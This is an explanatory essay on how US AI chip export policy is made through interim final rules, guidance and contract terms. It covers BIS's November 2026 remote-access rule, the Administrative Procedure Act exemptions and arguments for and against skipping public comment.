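# AI policy made through interim rules, guidance and procurement terms

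## How a rule can take effect without public debate

US federal agencies make a large part of the country's AI policy, often through technical documents such as export rules for computer chips, guidance to companies, enforcement announcements and clauses in government contracts. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, filed one such document for public inspection. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect three days later, on 19 November. The public may comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to the law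 firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

That order of events was lawful. BIS had issued an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without a prior proposal and usually invites comments afterwards. When US agencies use powers granted by Congress to issue binding regulations, a process called rulemaking, they must by default take public comment first. But the law contains many exceptions, and the statute BIS works under frees it from nearly the whole procedure. Defenders of such exceptions hold that specialists must sometimes act before the targets of a rule can adapt. Critics answer that a rule with wide effects needs debate before it binds anyone.

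### Salience

Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue or decision. In a 1986 article, the political scientist William Gormley argued that the politics of regulation vary with an issue's salience and technical complexity, and he named four types. Salient and fairly simple issues produce "hearing room politics", in which politicians and citizens' groups argue in the open. Salient and complex issues produce "operating room politics", in which the public cares about the result but specialists have the expertise. Issues that are neither salient nor complex produce "street-level politics", the everyday discretion of inspectors and clerks. Complex issues that few people follow produce "board room politics", in which officials settle matters largely with the firms that have a direct stake.

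AI does not fit neatly into one cell, because a subject and the instrument used to regulate it can differ in salience. Many people follow AI, but far fewer follow whether a customer's access exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a question on which much of the November 2026 rule depends. TPP is the measure of a chip's computing power that US export rules use to decide what to control. Morrison Foerster's lawyers, writing for clients with money at stake, identified that threshold and the method of adding up capacity across linked data centres as key issues for comment.

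An earlier chip rule suggests that even rules about a prominent technology can draw little public comment. In December 2024 BIS published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, a major tightening of the controls on China. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, listed 13 comments on the rule's docket as of 16 March 2025. That count is weak evidence on its own, since one trade association can write on behalf of hundreds of companies and firms also talk to officials directly. Still, 13 is a very small number for a rule about one of the most discussed technologies in the world.

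### The ordinary procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the 1946 US law that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Its default procedure for making rules is known to lawyers as notice and comment. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016), by the Congressional Research Service, describe much the same steps. Both bodies work for Congress.

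1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either its terms or a description of the subjects and issues involved.
2. Anyone may send written comments, in most cases through the website regulations.gov. The APA sets no minimum length for this period. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.
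3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones. It may revise the draft or abandon it.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose.
5. The rule takes effect, as a general matter no sooner than 30 days after publication. A "major" rule, one with a large effect on the economy, must wait 60 days under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), the 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by joint resolution.

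The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, in the White House, also reviews rules with the largest economic effects. The agency must give the office an assessment of each rule's costs, benefits and feasible alternatives.

The procedure has force because courts can set aside a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained in 1983 that a rule fails this test if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. The comments are part of the record on which the judge decides, so a company or citizens' group that filed a detailed objection can point in court to whatever the agency left unanswered. Agency lawyers draft rules with this in mind.

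### Good cause

An agency may skip the proposal and the comment period when it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding in the rule with a brief statement of reasons. The APA does not define these three grounds, and agencies often cite more than one. According to GAO, agencies call comment impracticable when they face a pressing deadline, contrary to the public interest in emergencies or when public safety is at risk, and unnecessary for technical corrections or when Congress has dictated the rule's content. A separate good cause clause lets agencies waive the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, and some courts apply a test there that is easier to meet.

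The Congressional Research Service grouped the cases in which judges accepted the exception. Some involved emergencies. In 2004, a federal appeals court upheld a rule on suspending pilots' certificates on security grounds, which the Federal Aviation Administration had issued without public comment after the attacks of September 11. In other cases, advance notice would itself have caused harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, energy officials issued, without warning, rules to equalise prices, and the court agreed that notice could have led to price discrimination and other market disruption. That reasoning could extend to any control that people can avoid by buying, selling or shipping early. In a further group, judges concluded that Congress had meant to waive the procedure. Courts otherwise read the exception narrowly, and a statutory deadline is usually not enough without some further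 urgency.

Agencies usually cite good cause as the basis for an interim final rule; GAO found that they did so for 71 per cent of the major ones it reviewed. The agency typically promises to answer significant comments and to issue a later final rule with any changes. Although it is called interim, the rule binds in full from its effective date, and the APA sets no deadline for issuing the final rule.

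An agency uses a direct final rule when it expects no opposition. It publishes the rule with the date it will take effect. If adverse comments arrive in time, the agency must withdraw the rule and either start again with a proposal or give up. One serious objection can therefore stop a direct final rule, whereas an interim final rule stays in force however many objections it receives. Agencies seldom use the direct form for major rules. GAO counted 12 major direct final rules between January 2013 and January 2025. The Department of Energy issued 11 of them, under a statute on energy and water conservation standards that provides for the method.

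### Categories outside the procedure

Other exceptions cover whole categories of rules, and an agency does not have to show urgency to use them. The APA exempts rules to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, agency management or personnel, or "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". It also exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure.

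The case for letting the Commerce Department move quickly on security matters, which bears directly on export controls, is older than the APA. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) traces the foreign affairs exception to arguments that began before the Second World War. When Congress considered an early version of the APA in 1939, Secretary of War Harry Woodring warned that it would drag the Army into "a hopeless tangle of red tape". The following year President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a bill that did exempt the military, partly because it failed to protect civilian departments with defence work, such as Commerce and the Treasury. He wanted their defence regulations made "with utmost promptness". The 1946 Act met part of that objection by attaching the exception to a function, whichever department performs it.

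The scope of the APA's foreign affairs function is disputed. Donohue finds that courts have narrowed it over the decades. In March 2025 the State Department tried to broaden it, declaring in a notice that all efforts by any federal agency to control the movement of goods, services, data or technology across US borders fall under that function. Read literally, that would exempt tariffs and import bans, as well as export controls, from notice and comment.

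Trade lawyers quoted in *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, an article by the news service Export Compliance Daily, doubted that a department could settle the question by issuing a notice. Lawrence Friedman of the firm Barnes Richardson said the first question was whether the notice had any legal effect, and that courts would decide the scope of the exception. John Magnus of the consultancy TradeWins thought the department wanted to avoid the kind of litigation that followed the tariffs of President Trump's first term. A former official told the service that the notice adds little for BIS's export rules because they already have their own exemption. It could matter more for another BIS office, which restricts imports of certain Chinese connected vehicles and drones. That office relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on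 economic measures in national emergencies that has no such exemption. Donohue thinks the courts' growing willingness to apply APA standards to security matters may well undermine the department's attempt.

The APA's exception for contracts and grants rests on the idea that the government may set terms for its own money and property much as a private buyer or donor does. An agency can put a condition on a grant, or a requirement on a supplier of AI software, without seeking comment under the APA. However, a separate procurement law requires agencies to seek comment on purchasing rules that significantly affect contractors, unless urgent circumstances prevent it. It does not cover the terms an agency negotiates in an individual contract.

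Interpretive rules and general statements of policy are exempt from the notice-and-comment procedure because, in theory, they don't change anyone's obligations. An interpretive rule gives the agency's reading of a law or regulation. A policy statement tells the public how the agency plans to use its discretion. Both are kinds of guidance, meaning agency documents that explain how the agency reads or will apply the law but formally have no binding force of their own.

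For almost eighteen years, the treatment of cloud computing under US export controls rested on an advisory opinion that BIS had no duty to consult the public about. The opinion, issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, said that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), until November 2026 export controls did not stop a data centre from giving customers remote use of chips that it would have needed a licence to ship to them.

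The APA also does not cover presidential orders, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Act does not apply to the President's own actions. Courts can still review whether those actions are constitutional.

### The export control exemption

Congress can also write an exemption into the statute that gives an agency its task. The pandemic relief law of 2020, for example, required the Small Business Administration to issue the rules for its emergency loans without regard to the APA's notice requirements. The exemption in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law under which BIS acts, is much broader, because it covers nearly all of BIS's work and has no end date.

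One sentence of the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts the functions that BIS exercises under ECRA from most of the APA. The exemption covers section 553, on rulemaking; sections 554 to 557, on hearings; and sections 701 to 706, under which people ordinarily sue an agency over its rules. Two exceptions concerning penalties preserve the right to notice and a hearing for a company accused of a violation. The exemption does not cover section 552, which requires agencies to publish their substantive rules, so BIS must publish its rules but need not propose them first.

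An agency that claims good cause has to give reasons, which a court can reject, but BIS needs only to cite the statute. The standard wording appears in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolongs the suspension of a September 2025 rule that had extended export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. BIS stated there that ECRA exempts the action from the requirements for a proposal, public participation and a delay before it takes effect. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyse the effects of certain rules on small businesses, but only where the law requires a proposal, so BIS prepared no analysis. BIS had received comments on the 2025 rule but did not consider them in the extension, deferring them to future rulemakings.

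Section 4821 requires advance notice to Congress instead of public notice. The President must notify the Senate's banking committee and the House's foreign affairs committee of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain its purpose. The provision does not specify how far in advance the notice must come, give the committees power to block the change, or require anyone to publish the notification.

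The Export Administration Act of 1979 was a little more demanding than ECRA. It followed a 1949 law that set up peacetime export controls, aimed partly at the Soviet bloc, which Congress renewed for almost twenty years largely without amendment (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The 1979 Act's section on procedure, printed in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), contained the same exemption from the APA that ECRA has now. But a second paragraph stated Congress's intent that BIS's predecessors should, "to the extent practicable", issue new controls in proposed form with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment". If a control had to take effect at once, Congress intended the agency to invite comments anyway, consider them fully and then reissue the regulation in final form.

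The 1979 Act last expired in 2001. For the next seventeen years, presidents kept the system running under the emergency economic powers of the 1977 law, and BIS's rules from that period commonly cited the APA's military and foreign affairs exception. ECRA then repealed the 1979 Act. It kept the exemption, dropped the paragraph on public participation and set no expiry date. It also provides a power to inform the public of changes in policy, regulations and procedures.

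How much exporters and the public lost in 2018 is debatable. The old paragraph only stated an intention, qualified by "to the extent practicable", and the same section barred APA suits, so a disappointed exporter could hardly have enforced it. Still, it set the expectation that a proposal would come first, and members of Congress could cite it against an agency that ignored it. The expiry date had similar limits. It required Congress to revisit the subject periodically, but after 2001 Congress let the law stay lapsed and the controls continued without it.

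ECRA does keep one comment requirement, in section 4817, which sets up an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. That process must include notice and comment, and BIS began it in November 2018 by requesting comments on 14 categories of technology, including AI and machine learning. ECRA's general powers to control exports, in sections 4812 and 4813, carry no such requirement, and BIS has based its AI chip controls on those powers. BIS can therefore control a technology that plainly counts as emerging without using the process that requires comment.

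The exemption still allows BIS to consult the public. It chose to ask for comments on the November 2026 rule, and it may publish a proposal first whenever it likes. Donohue notes that other security bodies have done so. The office that oversees the government's handling of sensitive information took comments for 60 days on a draft rule about controlled but unclassified material, and it also handled many phone calls and emails about the rule.

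### The instruments compared

In what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, BIS notifies a single company that a particular product, customer or destination now requires a licence. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, disclosed in August 2022 that it had received such a letter about sales of its most advanced chips to China, some weeks before BIS published a general rule. In a non-enforcement announcement, an agency states that it will not apply a rule that remains on the books. A contract clause is a term that the government, as buyer, requires a supplier to accept.

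| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Is comment required? | Who can review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | An agency with rulemaking power | Yes, often from the day of publication | Not beforehand, if an exception applies; agencies usually invite it afterwards | Courts under the APA, though not for BIS rules under ECRA; Congress under the CRA |
| Direct final rule | An agency with rulemaking power | Yes, from a stated date, unless adverse comments arrive | Yes, before the rule takes effect | Courts under the APA; Congress under the CRA |
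| Guidance | An agency, sometimes a single office within it | Not formally | No | Courts, if the document works as a binding decision; Congress, if it counts as a rule under the CRA |
| Letter to a single company | BIS | Yes, but only the company that receives it | No | Chiefly BIS itself, since ECRA closes off APA suits |
| Non-enforcement announcement | The agency that enforces the rule | No; the agency can resume enforcement | No | Courts rarely, because they leave most enforcement choices to agencies |
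| Contract clause | The purchasing agency, or the councils that write standard purchasing rules | Yes, the supplier that signs, and often its subcontractors | Not under the APA; the procurement law requires it for standard clauses with significant effects | Contract appeals boards and the Court of Federal Claims; GAO hears protests from bidders |

The agency named on a document has not always written it. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

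Agencies also use these instruments in combination. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which set worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips and for some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. In May 2025, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then had to work out which of the older requirements, now mixed in with the new ones, still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) published guidance that companies headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips even at sites abroad, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023, when BIS introduced it in another interim final rule. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the interim final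 rule of November 2026, about eighteen months after announcing that it would not enforce it.

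## The case for letting expert agencies act quickly

ECRA allows BIS to skip the proposal stage but does not require it to, so officials who use the exemption still need a reason. In the preamble to its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed with exporters that consultation before a control takes effect "can reduce unintended consequences", but added that it must sometimes "act quickly and decisively".

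Defenders of fast action, in government and in political theory, offer five main arguments. Some of these arguments support speed, meaning that a rule should bind before the public has commented. Some support secrecy, meaning that the agency should withhold its reasons or plans. Others support only delegation, meaning that an agency should write the rule instead of Congress, and the agency could do that equally well after a full comment period.

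### 1. Advance notice lets the targets prepare

BIS has defended acting quickly on the interim final rule of October 2022, its first large restriction on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A commenter had asked for longer delays before such rules take effect, to give companies time to study them. BIS answered that a six-month delay would also have given Chinese buyers "substantial time to acquire key pieces" of equipment and to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

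The argument has four premises:

1. The targets would learn something from the notice that they did not already expect.
2. They could use the notice period to do what the agency wants to prevent.
3. The advantage they gained would last.
4. The harm would exceed the harm from mistakes that prior comment would have caught.

The second and third premises are most plausible for durable goods. A chipmaking machine that reaches a Chinese factory before the rule takes effect keeps working for years. A customer who rents computing power from a data centre abroad cannot store it, but can use it to train a model in the meantime and keep the model. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, exporters needed a licence at once for new shipments of chips to the data centres it covers, but data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain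 one.

The first premise is weaker when officials have signalled a policy in advance. BIS cited remarks by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as an example of the administration "previewing policy and related controls". Morrison Foerster's lawyers wrote that companies had generally anticipated some parts of the November 2026 rule but not others. Even so, buyers who know only the general direction of policy must guess what to stockpile, whereas a published draft would list the products and thresholds.

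BIS has also described cases that the argument does not cover. When a commenter complained that the bureau used to consult before publishing, BIS replied that this may have been true of Export Control Reform, which moved items from the State Department's control list to Commerce's. The departments generally published proposals then because the items were already controlled and the changes were less urgent. The same reasoning applies to a proposal to relax a control, since its targets have no reason to stockpile.

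BIS does not claim that every delay is too harmful. It gave companies 30 days before most of the October 2023 rule took effect. The disagreement is therefore about how long a delay is acceptable. BIS could accept 30 days but not six months, and proposing a rule, then collecting and answering comments, ordinarily takes longer than 30 days. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how much buyers can acquire in each extra month, and how much they acquire anyway because of rumours.

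Targets can also adapt after a rule appears. In the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reported "persistent efforts to evade" its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It described how a customer might order a chip with slightly fewer transistors than the number that serves as a warning sign, then hire another company to package it into a product above the legal limit. Skipping the comment period does nothing to stop a customer who works from the published text, but revising the rule quickly afterwards might.

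### 2. The agency cannot publish some of its reasons

Commenters can answer an agency's reasoning only if they can see the evidence behind it. In the January 2025 preamble, BIS wrote that it had based its assessment of its controls partly on published reports, public comments and industry studies, and partly on other information the government holds. If that other information includes intelligence, publishing it could show the target how the United States obtained it.

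Acting quickly also helps agencies carry out diplomatic agreements. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already subject to them. On 9 October China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. After talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in South Korea, each government suspended its measure, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). BIS (2025) made the American suspension through a final rule without first publishing a proposal. American negotiators could not have guaranteed the suspension if BIS had first needed to propose it and consider comments.

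That case supports speed more than secrecy, since both governments made the outcome public. Secrecy matters mainly during the talks, when a published draft would reveal what a government was willing to give up. BIS also uses its diplomatic role as a legal ground. In the January 2025 rule, it claimed ECRA's exemption and, independently, the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions.

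Classified intelligence justifies skipping public comment only if it bears on the points that commenters would dispute and the agency cannot separate it from the rest of the rule. Agencies often can separate it. How to add up computing capacity across linked data centres, for instance, is an engineering and legal question that outsiders can discuss without seeing any intelligence. An agency could publish such provisions with its unclassified reasons and withhold the remainder. Advance notice might let buyers stockpile before the rule takes effect, but that is a separate argument for skipping comment and needs its own evidence.

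The argument also depends on someone outside the agency being able to check what the public cannot see. Congressional committees can do so in closed session. BIS also shares background on its controls, particularly in closed meetings, with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. Their members can test technical claims, but they don't represent the public, and their employers often have a stake in the answer.

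### 3. Technical thresholds need specialists and frequent revision

The October 2022 rule measured chips partly by trillions of operations per second. Commenters pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry used the word inconsistently. BIS agreed and worked with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee on a replacement metric, total processing performance. BIS had also learned that some chips outside the original limits were nearly as useful for training AI models, so the October 2023 rule restricted those too.

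The revisions continued. BIS had told chip factories to treat a design with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. By January 2025 it had concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the legal limit, and that factories often could not judge performance from a customer's design files. It therefore turned to facts that companies in the supply chain could verify, such as the manufacturing process and transistor count. A year later, a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) changed the licensing terms for certain chips going to China. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an outside laboratory had to test every shipment before export.

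Congress could not easily pass a statute for each of these changes. This argument assumes that technical limits go out of date quickly, that legislators lack the time and knowledge to revise them, and that the agency has the knowledge or can obtain it. The same problem arises outside export controls. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, warns drafters of AI laws about the legal obstacles to updating regulatory definitions rapidly.

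The chip record supports the first two premises better than the third. BIS found the flaw in its 2022 measure after the rule was in force, with help from the companies it regulates. Much of the relevant expertise lay outside the agency, which is a reason to consult early. Anyone defending the November 2026 rule, which BIS credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council, would have to show how BIS's technical knowledge reached the drafters.

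Setting a threshold also requires a value judgement about how much trade to give up to slow a rival's military progress. In *The Machinery of Government* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Heath defends officials who make such judgements. He argues that civil servants inevitably exercise discretion that politicians do not direct, and that they should be guided by principles the liberal state already accepts, such as efficiency, equality and liberty, instead of their own politics. He treats cost-benefit analysis as one way for them to stay neutral between citizens' competing values. An official who relied on Heath would therefore have to show how they weighed the costs and benefits. In the regulatory requirements section of the January 2025 rule, BIS estimated the paperwork, including 375 more licence applications a year, but not the lost sales.

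The need for expertise is a reason to delegate to agencies, but it is a reason for them to act quickly only where limits go out of date faster than an agency can propose and revise them.

### 4. Congress chose the arrangement, and voters choose the president

Critics object that unelected officials should not make choices of this size. Defenders reply that voters control these officials indirectly, by electing Congress and the president, who directs the agencies. Fergusson and colleagues write that Congress has delegated to the executive some of its express constitutional authority over foreign commerce. Congress also wrote the procedural exemption into ECRA.

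The law professor Jerry Mashaw (1985), in *Prodelegation*, argued that broad delegation can make government more responsive. Statutes are hard to amend, so a detailed one can lock in the preferences of an old majority. Under a broad statute, a new president can change policy in the direction voters have just chosen. Mashaw also argued that delegation does not let legislators escape blame, since voters can hold them accountable for passing a vague law as for any other vote.

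The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Chevron* (1984), as quoted in *Presidential Control of Elections* (2021), when it said that agencies are "not directly accountable to the people" but the president is. In 2024 the Court abandoned *Chevron*'s rule that judges should defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but the point about accountability does not depend on that rule. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), written before she joined the Court, Elena Kagan argued that presidential direction makes the bureaucracy "more transparent and responsive to the public" than other forms of control do.

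Other theorists defend agencies for the opposite reason, their distance from elected politicians. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied regulation in the European Union, argued that "non-majoritarian" regulators can keep long-term commitments that politicians facing elections would break. He thought them legitimate only under conditions that included a limited task, published reasons, and review by courts.

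Matthew Stephenson argues in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that moderately insulating agencies from presidential control can serve the majority better than full control. Suppose the typical voter's preferred policy is at 0, and successive presidents want +10 and −10. If a permanent bureaucracy that prefers +2 has half the say, policy moves between +6 and −4. Its average distance from the voter's preference falls from 10 to 5, even though the bureaucracy leans slightly to one side.

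BIS cannot rely on both defences at once. The president appoints its leaders, the White House can direct its rules, and ECRA removes the usual court review that Majone's account requires. Its democratic standing therefore rests mainly on the president and Congress. That is enough only if voters can connect a chip rule with the president and care enough to let it affect their vote, and if Congress can take the power back. ECRA has no expiry date, so if Congress changed its mind, it would need to pass a new law, probably over a veto.

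Even if all this is true, it supports only delegating decisions to agencies. A president can direct an agency to publish a proposal as easily as an interim final rule. Congress's exemption makes the faster route lawful, but under ECRA, BIS decides when to use it.

### 5. Low public attention leaves room for compromise

Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon made this argument about Congress in Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021), writing that it passes bipartisan laws "not despite a lack of public attention, but because of it". When an issue is prominent, members of the opposition fear that a popular bill will help the president's party, and primary voters may punish them for cooperating. When an issue is obscure, nobody counts the vote as a win for the other side. Their example was a bill authorising $250 billion for research, technology and semiconductor production,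 which had passed the Senate with 68 votes but not yet the House. They also cited the political scientist Frances Lee's finding that a president's involvement in an issue tends to increase partisan disagreement over it.

Yglesias and Bazelon wrote about elected legislators who bargain across party lines. Their idea applies to agencies only under further assumptions. Officials with different priorities must be bargaining inside the government, for example over trade and security. Publicity must make their positions harder to reconcile. Their compromise must also take account of people outside the negotiations. Critics doubt this last assumption because an obscure process may suit industry best.

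The history of the chip controls is consistent with the argument but does not establish it. Morrison Foerster describes a progressive, if uneven, expansion of the controls since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. The one rule that a new administration promptly abandoned, the AI Diffusion Rule, had drawn protests from industry and allied governments. But both parties have also been wary of China, which could have produced the same continuity even if the rules had been made in full public view.

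The argument also conflicts with the previous one. If voters control agencies through the president, they need to know what the president's officials are doing, but quiet compromise works because most voters do not know. Lee's finding raises another problem, because presidential direction could itself make an issue more partisan. A need for quiet also does not justify skipping a comment period. The December 2024 chip rule drew 13 comments, too few to turn a technical subject into a partisan fight.

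### The procedures these arguments support

| Argument | What it supports | A procedure that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets will stockpile or reroute | Speed, for new restrictions on goods that buyers can store | Immediate effect, then comment and a fixed date for the final rule |
| Evidence includes intelligence | Secrecy for particular facts | A published draft with unclassified reasons; closed review of the rest |
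| Negotiations depend on quick or confidential action | Speed, and secrecy while talks last | Immediate action, with reasons published after the agreement |
| Thresholds need expertise and revision | Delegation; speed for urgent updates | Prior comment on the method, faster changes to the numbers |
| Congress and voters authorised the agency | Delegation | Either a proposal or an interim final rule |
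| Quiet allows compromise | Low publicity while officials bargain | Private drafting, then an ordinary proposal |

One document can contain provisions that need different treatment. The risk of stockpiling could justify putting the November 2026 restriction on chip shipments into force at once, but it does not explain why BIS used the same document to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule without first proposing to do so. BIS had stopped enforcing that rule eighteen months earlier, and exporters could usefully have commented in that time on which parts to keep, since BIS did keep some, including an exception for chip manufacturing.

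## The case for public deliberation before the rule

Critics of rules like the one BIS issued in November 2026 want debate before a rule takes effect, but they disagree about who should hold it. Some would let agencies keep writing the rules if they first publish a proposal, take comments and answer the serious objections. Others argue that Congress should decide a question as large as who may buy the most advanced chips, and that agency consultation cannot replace a vote.

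BIS could satisfy the procedural version under current law, since ECRA permits it to publish proposals. Only Congress can satisfy the legislative version, and it could do so by passing a statute that few people outside its committees had read.

### The arguments

Jerry Mashaw, whose 1985 article defended broad delegation, later wrote one of the fullest defences of the procedural version. In *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018) he argued that officials owe reasons to the people they bind, because an official who gives none treats them as objects to manage rather than as people able to judge an argument and reject it. The two works are compatible, since the article is about who may decide and the book is about how they must do it.

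An interim final rule also comes with reasons, which BIS sets out in long preambles. Mashaw's argument therefore requires comment beforehand only if an agency's reply to objections is worth less once the rule is in force. It may be, because by then officials have publicly committed themselves and companies have already cancelled orders or redesigned products. Exporters who objected to the October 2022 chip rule waited a year for BIS to publish its reply and had to comply in the meantime.

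A more practical argument is that outsiders know things the agency does not. Publishing a draft of BIS's October 2022 rule would probably have revealed the problem with the undefined term "operations" before anyone had to comply. The argument is strongest for definitions, thresholds and side effects, and weaker for judgements about a foreign military's intentions, where the government often has better information. It doesn't require a large response, since a single chip engineer can point out a faulty unit.

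The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that public power is arbitrary unless the people under it can effectively contest what it does. That is a reason for consultation even if it never improves a rule. Large chip companies can already get meetings with officials, and a public docket gives small resellers, which usually can't, the same formal way to comment. But commenting is much less useful when the agency has no duty to reply, and BIS has none under ECRA, even when it has invited the comments.

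Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) rejects the argument that experts should make decisions because they will decide better. Citizens who can neither follow nor influence a decision have to defer blindly, and they may not notice when policy moves away from their interests and values over time. Lafont wants citizens to be able to force officials to justify a policy in public, though she does not expect everyone to master the details. She counts lawsuits as one way to force a justification, because a court case can start a debate that elected officials have avoided.

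The political scientist Theodore Lowi described this drift in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). Congress passes a statute with a worthy purpose and few standards, the agency fills the gap by bargaining with the best-organised groups, and the bargain becomes policy although no majority voted for it. Lowi wanted courts to strike down such statutes, as the Supreme Court had done in 1935. He also proposed that laws creating regulatory programmes expire after a fixed period so that Congress would have to review them, which it never has to do with ECRA.

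The recent history of chip sales to China gives Lowi's argument some support. According to Joe Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), the Trump administration announced in April 2025 that it would ban sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under the existing limits. It reversed that decision a few months later and said in December 2025 that it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200. Mashaw's 1985 point about new presidents does not apply to these changes, because one president made them all within nine months under the same statute.

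### Why the courts rarely help

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to claim large powers. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. The Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. It noted that the agency had found the power in a little-used part of an old statute, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar scheme.

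In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen objected to paying for the observers that regulators required on their boats. The Court abandoned *Chevron*'s rule of deference to agencies, holding that the APA requires judges to interpret the law for themselves. It added that Congress can still give an agency discretion, but that judges must then check that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set.

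Both decisions strengthen the legislative version in general, but neither is easy to use against BIS. *Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the APA, and ECRA exempts BIS from that section. A company could still sue BIS for violating the Constitution or acting wholly outside its powers, though the Court stressed in a 2025 nuclear licensing case that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. A criminal defendant could also argue that ECRA did not authorise the rule, but few exporters would break a rule to test it.

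The major questions doctrine is also harder to apply because ECRA expressly authorises controls on exports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a 2025 opinion that the doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the president wide discretion. The Court has not adopted that view. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) it held that the emergency powers law of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. But tariffs, unlike export controls, are a form of tax, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, and the 1977 law does not mention them.

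BIS looks most exposed to legal challenge over remote access to chips. In January 2026 it still did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That month the House passed a bill to give BIS power over them. A challenger could argue, as in *West Virginia*, that Congress had considered granting the power and had not done so. BIS reduced that risk by attaching the November rule's licence requirement to shipments of chips, which are plainly exports.

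### Who makes the complaint

Business, environmental and free-market groups have objected to agencies skipping procedure. On 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, six trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and the National Association of Manufacturers, wrote to President Biden. In the letter, published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC (2025)), they asked him to stop issuing "last-minute regulations" outside the standard process. They complained that BIS had not published a proposal or an advance notice inviting information, and had not consulted industry or academics. They also understood that BIS was about to amend its December 2024 chip rule while the comment period was still open.

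In *Access Denied* (2025), the Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar complaint about the next administration. The group examined final rules that six agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. By its count, the agencies bypassed ordinary notice and comment in 182 of 591 rules, or 31 per cent. They cited good cause in nearly two-thirds of those cases and gave no reason in a quarter.

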